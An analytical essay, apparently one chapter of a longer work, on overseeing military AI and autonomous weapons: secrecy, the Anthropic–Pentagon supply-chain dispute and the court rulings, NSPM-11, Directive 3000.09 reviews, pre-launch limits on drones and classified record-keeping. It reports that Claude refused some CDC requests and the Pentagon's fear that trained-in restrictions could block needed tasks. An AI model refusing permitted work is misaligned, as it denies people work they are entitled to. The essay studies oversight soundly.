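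A committee could ask the developer directly, but that became harder on 20 November 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, according to a notice published with Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The order covers all federal contracts, but it would immediately affect a committee investigating the lorry.

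### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes secret institutions much harder to hold to account. The title refers to the use of an opaque model inside a secret institution. The public cannot see most national security decisions, although they are among the most consequential a government makes. It relies on a few insiders to check them: members of Congress, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of American agencies). These insiders can judge only what they can understand and trace, and nobody can fully explain how a learned model reaches its output. When an agency hands part of a decision to such a model, the insiders lose some of their ability to check it, even though their clearances have not changed.

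In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) writes that, in practice, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, or even which incidents to investigate. They may also have little wish to find out, because both American parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

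Someone who has worked in a secret programme might object that lawyers, inspectors and committees already oversee submarines, spy satellites and covert operations without being able to design them, relying on experts for the details. Inspectors general also oversee intelligence analysts, even though they cannot directly observe how an analyst reaches a judgment. The Pentagon has also written rules for itself, including Directive 3000.09.

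The objection defeats the strong version of the argument, that an opaque model cannot be overseen at all. An inspector can use test results and records of use to find out how often the drone's model mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles, without understanding the model's weights. Past experience also suggests that agencies can disclose more than they like to admit. Patel points out that Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and that the published versions, though partly blacked out, let outsiders judge whether agencies followed the rules.

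Existing oversight works best on distinct events. A covert operation has a start date and an official who approved it, so a law can require notice to Congress. Patel observes that AI supporting battlefield command may run in the background around the clock, which leaves Congress to decide what should trigger a notice. Overseers can also question an analyst about a decision, but a model's explanation of its output may not match what produced it. The internal offices that would do the checking have often lacked access and staff, and when Patel wrote in July 2025, oversight personnel were being cut deeply.

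An inspector can work around an opaque model with good tests and logs, so the premise about understanding is the weakest. The premise about tracing is the strongest, because a security clearance is of little help if the contractor has the training data, the army has the logs and neither shows them to the inspector.

### A developer that cannot see the use

Deeks also considers less traditional checks, such as allies and technology companies. Patel doubted that companies would restrain the government, because they were promoting military AI and warning against regulation. Anthropic and the Pentagon each had incomplete information in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the military use of Claude and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

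The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and once it has delivered a model it cannot access, change or switch it off. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic lacked this access even though it had a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting.

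The Pentagon could see how the model was used but not how training had shaped it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before deployment, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The tests can show how a model responds to the prompts used, but they cannot identify every request it might refuse.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a similar clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and warned that the Pentagon would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply the model. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon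 formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, then gave its own offices 180 days to remove the products.

The Pentagon's case is partly about authority. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations, and on this view a private supplier should have no veto over a lawful operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions, which would be hard to accept in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon's case is also about reliability. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An officer planning a rescue cannot risk discovering a new refusal that night. Other suppliers had not asked for such limits.

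Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could do safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the company had based the limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise. The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that it had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

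In one incident, the lack of information added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. A company that cannot see prompts has few other ways to find out how its model is used, but the Pentagon took the question as a sign that Anthropic might object while troops were in action. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason for the designation.

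Each side's worry was reasonable given what it could see. Anthropic could not monitor whether the Pentagon kept to the limits on use, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's good faith, and the Pentagon could have breached those limits without Anthropic knowing. The Pentagon could reduce its own uncertainty by running thousands of realistic prompts on its secure network, but it would still depend on Anthropic's good faith for situations nobody had thought to test. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside autonomous weapons, but outsiders have no way to check whether it is.

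### Two rulings under two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The federal district court in California ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table also draws on the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

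| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Technical risk | No greater than with any other "black box" model | Trained-in restrictions could block tasks the Pentagon needs |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated for criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
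| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | The court set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

The rulings disagree less about what "supply chain risk" means than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the California court could reasonably find no bad motive, but held that the statute before it does not require one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and considered only what the company does to the model. But the courts reached opposite conclusions on retaliation.

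The two courts also focused on different stages of a model's life cycle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model after delivery, and noted that the government had largely dropped its claim about backdoor access. The appeals court in Washington looked at what the company builds into a model before delivery. A model that its maker can no longer access can still contain a restriction that appears only under unusual conditions, so the finding that decided the California case did not settle the Washington one.

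Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists sabotage and maliciously introduced functions before it adds "or otherwise manipulate", and Henderson would have limited that last phrase to similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review adds that an ordinary ability to push software updates might now qualify as a risk. The majority answered that the statute concerns what happens to a military system, and that a disabled system is equally useless whatever the supplier intended.

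The ruling could affect what suppliers write down. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. A cautious supplier might respond by describing such restrictions less openly, which would leave the next buyer knowing less about the product. It might equally decide to disclose them, because a restriction the Pentagon discovered for itself would look much worse. The stronger effect will depend on how officials treat the next company that discloses a limit.

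As of early December 2026, the Pentagon is allowed to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed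 three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### NSPM-11 and its unpublished parts

While the lawsuits were pending, the government wrote its position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. It also ordered the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09.

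NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

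This ban makes documentation more reliable, because if a supplier cannot change a model silently, the documented version is more likely to be the one in use. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault could not switch the model off on its own, and would have to persuade an official to act. If the system is classified, the developer may not know who is using it or for what, and so could not say how urgent the repair is. The ban's wording covers the capability to interfere, which a purely contractual limit on use does not give. Crowell & Moring nevertheless read the memorandum as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

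Adopted systems must also be controllable. NSPM-11 defines a system as controllable if its operation and results can be monitored and it is possible to "take corrective action as needed". This resembles the monitoring and intervention that Article 14 requires, but the definition doesn't specify who must be able to monitor and intervene, or by when. An army could argue that it controls a drone without a radio link if a second drone films the strike and engineers retrain the model the following week, which would be too late to satisfy Article 14.

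The accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met at every level of command, but the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. They don't cover a foreign driver whose lorry the drone destroys, though the law of armed conflict still applies. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

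NSPM-11 replaced a more detailed memorandum that the White House (2024) issued under President Biden. The earlier memorandum's accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for closer scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy group, criticises NSPM-11 for offering no equivalent. The administration that issued NSPM-11 believes earlier rules imposed undue bureaucracy and slowed the forces down. It did order the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, to produce a new governance policy. That policy must include reporting requirements and follow the civilian rules where appropriate.

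The policy was due by 3 September. The next memorandum, NSPM-12, re-established the committee that was supposed to help write it, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity*. But no public version of the policy seems to have appeared by early December. Common testing methods were due for White House review a month later and were to be published only "where appropriate".

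NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by 3 September. The 2024 memorandum had one too, and some subjects, such as how to counter an enemy's AI, clearly need it. But an annex can also contain exceptions, and a reader of the public text cannot tell whether it adds safeguards for the most dangerous systems or exempts them from the published rules. A contractor or tester without access could follow those rules without knowing that the annex contains different ones.

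## Moving human judgment to before and after the mission

When nobody can communicate with a weapon during its mission, people can still decide beforehand what it may attack and check afterwards what it did attack. American policy already allows this, because the judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires can end with the decision to deploy the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The officer who decides needs some way to ensure that the weapon still follows the decision after it loses contact.

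### Limits, caps and training

An officer can load four kinds of limit into a drone before take-off.

| Limit | How the drone applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock disarms the warhead at a set time | Rarely, unless the officer allows too long |
| Number of attacks | A counter; a one-way drone has only one | Several drones may each use their allowance on the same target |
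| Area | Software compares the drone's position with a stored boundary | Jamming or forged satellite signals give a false position |
| Type of target | The recognition model must report a listed type with a minimum score | The model mistakes a lorry for a listed vehicle |

The limits that are hardest to defeat are the ones least related to the target. A time limit, for example, runs on a clock that needs no outside signal, but it does not prevent the drone from mistaking an ambulance for a radar. The limit on target type is meant to prevent that, but it depends on the same model whose mistakes it should contain. An officer therefore has to choose the time and area on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong. Commanders could also sign the settings electronically, so that the drone will not arm if somebody widens the area without a new signature.

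An army can cap the number of drones per operator through control software that assigns each drone to a named person and blocks any launch above the cap. The fan-out formula gives a ceiling only for drones in contact with their operator, since the operator cannot supervise the others. For drones out of contact, the cap should reflect how many missions one officer can think through before launch. If it takes ten minutes to study a search area, 20 areas take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and by then the first assessment is out of date.

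Instructors can use planted errors to train officers, as well as to test analysts. They would put errors, such as a map that omits a new refugee camp, into recommendations and mission plans, and would keep testing the officers after the course ends. To enforce this, the control station could unlock only for operators who had recently passed. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, but it does not require planted errors.

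*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive it, and defensive systems that cannot wait that long would be exempt. The rule would stop software from presenting a target and immediately firing. But an analyst can approve a bad target as easily in five seconds as in one, and the rule does little when a drone is jammed and its operator cannot see the target.

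After the mission, a reviewer compares the order, the log and independent evidence of what the drone hit. A unit could enforce this by withholding the next launch permit until the reviewer has filed the review. In heavy fighting that might ground the unit, so a commander might instead require reviews of a random sample of missions, plus every strike that may have hurt civilians.

### What happens when contact ends

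Directive 3000.09's rule about the commander's intentions is close to a safe default, because a drone must break off if it cannot keep to the intended time and area and has no link for receiving further input. But losing the link alone does not trigger the rule. A drone that is still inside its area and its half-hour is operating as its commander intended, and the army has to decide separately whether it should continue. The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while achieving the mission, so the requirement does not mean that a weapon should never attack.

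Permission should also lapse when the facts behind it change, such as when a ceasefire begins or refugees reach the road. Headquarters may have this information when the drone does not. Short permits can partly solve this problem. The control station sends the drone a signed permit that lasts five minutes and renews it continually while the link works. If the situation changes, the operator cancels the permit, and if jamming blocks the cancellation, the permit still expires within five minutes. The drone can detect a few changes itself, such as a target driving out of the permitted area.

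### The American senior review

These limits are useless on a weapon that cannot keep to them. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes senior officials check this twice:

1. The programme establishes whether its weapon is autonomous. A drone that an operator sends after "a particular model of tank" is, because the directive does not accept a type of target as a specific target group.
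2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

A working group of officials from testing, legal, AI and military offices assembles the file but does not make the decision. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said the group's job was to "put the paper package together". The table summarises what the officials must verify.

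| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that it works, including training and doctrine |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the commander's intentions, or stops or asks | No separate item |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
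| Testing | Plans exist | Realistic tests are complete, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist | Use will comply |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

Time, area and bystanders are separate items only at the first stage, when the weapon may exist only as a design. Before fielding, the directive's general testing rules still cover time and area, but the three signatories do not have to confirm them separately.

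In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive calls the review a "simple checklist" based on existing rules. The article also says people wrongly believe the directive restricts research and prototypes. Laboratory work and field experiments need no senior approval, but the directive counts any weapon in operational use as fielded, even a prototype. A unit therefore cannot treat the combat use of an autonomous drone as an experiment.

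Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, again against equipment only.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

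The exemption for unmanned vehicles is the easiest to stretch. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". A supply robot with an autonomous cannon would need no senior approval, and if it strayed near enemy tanks, it could fire at them in its own defence even though they have people inside. Breaking Defense also notes that the 2023 revision exempts base defences supervised remotely. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody watching. It would still count as "operator-supervised" because the directive defines that category by the weapon's design, whether or not the link is working. Programmes that claim an exemption are supposed to document the reason before development and again before fielding.

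The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the officials who would otherwise sign requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The loophole is limited, because the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality. But the directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, and without the senior review, perhaps nobody outside the programme's own service will check whether the tests were good enough.

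### What is known of its use

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

Since then the Pentagon has said less. In August 2023 a senior official said that the updated process had started but was "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. As of March 2026, officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

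*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the U.S. defence act for fiscal 2026, now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the system and the expected duration. This makes it harder to keep issuing open-ended waivers in secret, though the details can go into a classified annex.

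The number of candidates for review could soon rise steeply. The administration requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027, up from $225 million, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often. The June memorandum that ordered the overdue update also requires annual reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

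Checks after fielding look weaker than the directive suggests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, includes some projects at an early stage, and may not include weapons that require senior review. Still, people can only review a mission afterwards if someone planned to collect the data.

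On 12 June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions about the coming revision. Gallego (2026) wanted to know how the Pentagon would:

- prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations
- balance speed against the risk that enemies manipulate weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians
- protect civilians in countries that host American forces

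Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that enemies might use such incidents to deprive the United States of its foreign bases, whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who works on reducing civilian harm. The deadline for answers was 26 June. Gallego had received no reply about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

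The question about manipulation is the most useful for limits set before launch, because an enemy who knows a drone's target profile can park a decoy beside a clinic. None of the six questions covers how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the senior review. NOTUS also describes a Senate bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

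### Legal reviews of a model that changes

A weapons review asks whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Working from a description of the weapon and its intended use, lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They may approve it with conditions. The United States has not ratified the protocol that contains Article 36, but its own rules require similar reviews, including for modified weapons.

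For a drone with a learned model, the hard question is whether the weapon can be directed at a specific target, because the answer depends on test results. Lawyers might approve a model that wrongly reports 2 in 100 civilian lorries as targets, but only for roads without civilian traffic. An artillery shell stays the same after approval, but retraining could raise the drone's error rate to 5 in 100, leaving the legal opinion based on an outdated figure.

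A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, calls for a set trigger for new Article 36 reviews of decision-support systems. It treats as unsettled whether the law already requires a new review when the model is updated, retrained or replaced. The directive sets a trigger for the American senior review. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those already approved that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether retraining a drone to recognise striped trucks meets that test depends on how broadly the earlier approval was worded, and programmes have a strong incentive to word it broadly.

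Lawyers cannot realistically review every version in full if engineers retrain the model monthly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September memo allows ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Even that would take up a third of the time before the next version. It would be better to repeat the full review only when the facts the lawyers relied on have changed. If a new version has the same targets and surroundings as the reviewed one and makes no more errors on civilian vehicles, a short check could be enough. A new type of target, a new theatre or a worse error rate would require another full review.

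### Draft procedures from Australia

The Cove's article starts with an officer who receives a target recommendation at 02:47. An ally supplied the model, the confidence is 0.94, and the officer has 90 seconds to decide, of which the legal adviser gets 30. No Australian procedure covers the situation, so the officer has to invent one. The article offers five drafts for units to adapt:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each aloud.
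- The unit flags targets whose training data is suspect, including anything from a partner or a recently updated model. A flag changes the paperwork and the later review, but does not stop the strike.
- A second person must authorise strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, or those that a partner recommends.
- The legal adviser asks five questions, among them whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
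- A strike that relied on AI leads to a recorded review, and higher headquarters combines the records.

The question about independent evidence is the best part because it addresses the most common reason human approval fails. The timing is less convincing. Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each question and its answer, and the spoken exchange and the second authority must also fit into the same 90 seconds. The article allows a shorter version in urgent cases, but those are the cases the procedures were meant to solve. The flags may also lose their meaning, because almost every target would carry one in a coalition that shares an ally's frequently updated model. The article presents the procedures as examples to try out and gives no trial results.

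For a drone that may lose its link, a unit could go through the same exchange before launch, when the unit usually has more than 90 seconds.

### Legal limits inside the software

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which software would check each act an AI system proposes against machine-readable legal instruments before the system carries it out. AULA would register every AI system, tie it to an identified person or organisation that answers for it, and link the legal instruments to it cryptographically. Withdrawing the system's authority would work as a legal kill switch. The paper is mainly about commercial AI agents, but its definition includes autonomous weapons, and it proposes treating a military mission plan as one of these legal instruments.

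For the drone, the instrument might allow an attack only on a listed radar vehicle, inside a set area, before 14:30, and under a named officer's authority. The architecture would make it much easier to find out who gave the drone permission, which an ordinary settings file may not record.

The instrument would help less with the judgments that matter most. Software can check a time exactly, but a drone cannot measure whether civilian harm would be "excessive". Even the check on target type relies on the recognition model. If the model classifies a lorry as a radar vehicle, the instrument finds a listed target and permits the attack. Withdrawing authority also requires a communications link, unless the permission expires automatically. Blycha and colleagues list defence use as one of the architecture's limits and practical testing as an open question.

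### Thirty minutes in a five-kilometre box

One mission shows how these devices work together. A commander wants to destroy the vehicles whose radar guides an enemy's air-defence missiles, and intelligence indicates that one or two of them are in a square of farmland 5 kilometres on each side. A satellite photographed the square at 13:50. A drone will search it from 14:00 to 14:30.

The order permits one attack, on a vehicle that both transmits an air-defence signal and looks like one of three listed models. It forbids attacks within 200 metres of five mapped farmhouses, which rules out only about 0.6 of the area's 25 square kilometres. The operator approves any attack while the link works. The drone counts as autonomous because it can also search for a type of target on its own, and no exemption applies because it is attacking. It therefore needs both senior approvals, and the lawyers must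 have reviewed the model version on board.

At 14:06 the drone reports a match. The operator sees soldiers carrying stretchers to an ambulance parked beside the radar vehicle, and refuses.

At 14:10 a jammer cuts the link and blocks satellite navigation. The drone now estimates its position from its own movement. Assume it flies at 40 metres per second and the error grows by 1 per cent of the distance flown. By 14:30 it could be 480 metres from its estimated position. To guarantee that it stays inside the square, it has to keep 500 metres from each edge, which shrinks the search area to 16 square kilometres. Its sensors cover a strip 500 metres wide, or 1.2 square kilometres a minute. Its next action depends on the default the commander chose before launch.

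| Default after link loss | Latest attack | Area it can search alone | Age of the satellite photograph by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at once | 14:10 | None | 20 minutes |
| Continue until a five-minute permit expires | 14:15 | 6 km² | 25 minutes |
| Continue until the order expires | 14:30 | All 16 km² | 40 minutes |

Returning at once is safest for anyone on the ground, but it lets a jammer protect the radar. The five-minute permit leaves a reasonable chance of success, about 38 per cent if a vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the smaller square. The longest option makes finding a target likely, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the original square in six minutes, so by 14:30 the traffic on its roads could have changed completely three times since contact ended.

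Suppose the commander chose the longest option. At 14:17 the drone finds a listed vehicle 150 metres from a farmhouse and flies on. At 14:22 it follows another towards the edge of the area and breaks off. At 14:26 it finds one in an open field and dives. If it had not attacked by 14:30, the clock would have disarmed the warhead.

The reviewers have the order, the settings, ten minutes of log and pictures that a second drone took at 15:00. The pictures show a burnt radar vehicle next to a burnt ambulance. The drone kept to every limit, but the log shows that the operator knew by 14:06 that medics were working beside one of these vehicles, and had four minutes to recall the drone or shorten its permission. The reviewers can ask why nobody did. They can also change the next order, for example by requiring the drone to return if it loses its link wherever an operator has seen medical vehicles.

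### Consent to a type of target

The main objection to deciding in advance is that the commander adopts a policy about a type of target, and no human judges the individual attack. In the ambulance example, the commander agreed at 14:00 to the destruction of radar vehicles in that square, but nobody agreed to destroy this one at 14:26 with an ambulance beside it. The legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on facts like these.

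A defender can reply, as in the debate over dignity, that an officer who sets tight limits has already made the decision. That holds if any listed vehicle in the square would be a lawful target regardless of what was near it, so the possible attacks must be few and similar. Time and area limits help because they reduce the variety of possible attacks.

The risk to bystanders depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Suppose the warhead endangers anyone within 50 metres, a circle of about 0.008 square kilometres. If five people are outdoors at random places in the 25 square kilometres of farmland, about one strike in 640 would endanger a bystander. In a town with 500 people outdoors per square kilometre, each strike would endanger about four. The farmland figure is optimistic, since people do not spread out at random and medics go where the soldiers are, but no plausible adjustment would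 make the two risks comparable.

The common comparison with artillery is fair only for short delays. A shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, while the drone struck 26 minutes after launch and 16 minutes after anyone last saw its pictures.

The objection is weakest for a ship's gun that shoots at missiles for a few minutes, because missiles carry no people and almost nothing relevant to the judgment can change in that time. It is also weak for an anti-radar drone over empty desert. It becomes serious when the targets are armoured vehicles on a road with civilian traffic, where a crew may also be trying to surrender, and it gets stronger the longer a patrol lasts.

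The objection to relying on approval given before the mission is strongest when the targets are people. A radar vehicle can still be identified as one after half an hour, but a fighter who drops a rifle or collapses from a wound stops being a lawful target within seconds, so even a five-minute permit is too long for a drone that hunts people without a communications link.

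## Keeping records and reviews that work under classification

Setting limits on a weapon before launch and reviewing a strike afterwards achieve little if no one in a position to object is allowed to read the records. Police forces have a milder version of this problem, because disclosing details of their AI systems would help the people they are looking for. EU law already provides a way to inspect those systems.

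### Files that stay with the police

Under Article 78(3) of the AI Act, police and migration authorities that provide their own high-risk systems keep the technical file on their premises, where inspectors with the right clearance may read it. The inspectors are independent of the police. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, each member state must give the task to its data protection authority or to another body appointed under the same conditions. The Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page adds that such authorities can examine documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties.

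An inspector has to know that a system exists before asking for its file. Article 49(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, therefore creates a non-public section of the EU's database of high-risk AI, which only the Commission and the inspecting authorities may open. Each entry names the supplier, the product and its purpose, but omits some items that other suppliers must register, such as a description of the system's inputs and operating logic. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the items that do not apply to police and migration systems. The duty to keep these files starts only in December 2027, so no one knows yet how well the inspections work.

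A defence ministry could copy much of this arrangement, but the rule on premises covers authorities that provide their own systems. Companies build most weapons, and a different company may have trained the model inside, so contracts would have to oblige all of them to open their part of the file. Programme officials could also refuse to show the satellite pictures to an inspector with a clearance by deciding that the inspector had no need to know about them. The law would have to treat an inspection as a need to know in itself, and the ministry would have to put an inspector on every compartment's list before anything went wrong. Fines would have little effect because the state would be paying itself, so the power to suspend a weapon's approval would matter more.

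This creates security risks. An inspector on every access list knows more than almost anyone in the ministry, and foreign intelligence services would try hard to recruit that person. A full register of secret AI programmes would be just as attractive a target. The register could list only an entry number, a classification level and the office responsible, which is enough for an inspector to ask for the file. Programme offices might still leave out software they do not regard as a weapon, such as a target-recommendation tool.

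### One file in three layers

Readers with different clearances can share a file if the ministry writes it in layers, with a secret full version, a restricted version for allies and a public summary. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* already requires the Pentagon's notices to Congress about waived senior reviews to be unclassified, and allows a classified annex. Officials therefore have to decide what to withhold, which usually produces a more informative document than deciding what to release.

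The table does the same for the drone that searches roads for armoured vehicles, using invented figures.

| Item | Full file (Secret) | Allies' version (Restricted) | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attack 14 listed vehicle models on roads, by day, from below 300 metres | Attack armoured vehicles on roads by day | Attacks military vehicles, not people on foot |
| Training data | 40,000 pictures and their sources, including satellites | Number of pictures by season and landscape | Includes civilian vehicles |
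| Test results | All 3,000 trials, with the conditions and every mistake | Error rates by terrain and weather | Who ran the tests, and whether the drone met the ministry's limit |
| Known limits | The paint, nets and civilian vehicles that confuse the model | "Do not use in snow" | Operators receive a list of limits |
| Link loss | Every possible setting and the length of each permit | The setting for joint operations | Whether the drone may attack without a link |
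| Changes | Each version, its data and the reason for it | The current version, and which tests still apply | Date of the last full review |
| Records of use | All logs and pictures | Those from joint operations | Number of inquiries into civilian harm |

An allied commander could use the middle column to decide whether to let the drone fly over a snowy valley, but a spy who stole that column would not learn which paint defeats the model. The public column contains little that an enemy could not find out by jamming a few drones. But a legislator could learn from it that the army has a weapon that attacks without a link, which is enough to start asking questions.

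The shorter versions can mislead even if every statement in them is true. Suppose 2,700 of the trials took place on dry roads and produced 3 mistakes, and 300 took place in snow and produced 18. The overall error rate is 21 in 3,000, or 0.7 per cent, so a summary could truthfully report that the drone is wrong less than once in 100 trials, even though it is wrong six times in 100 in snow. Someone cleared to read both versions should check the short one for secrets and also confirm that it would not lead its reader to a different decision than the full one would.

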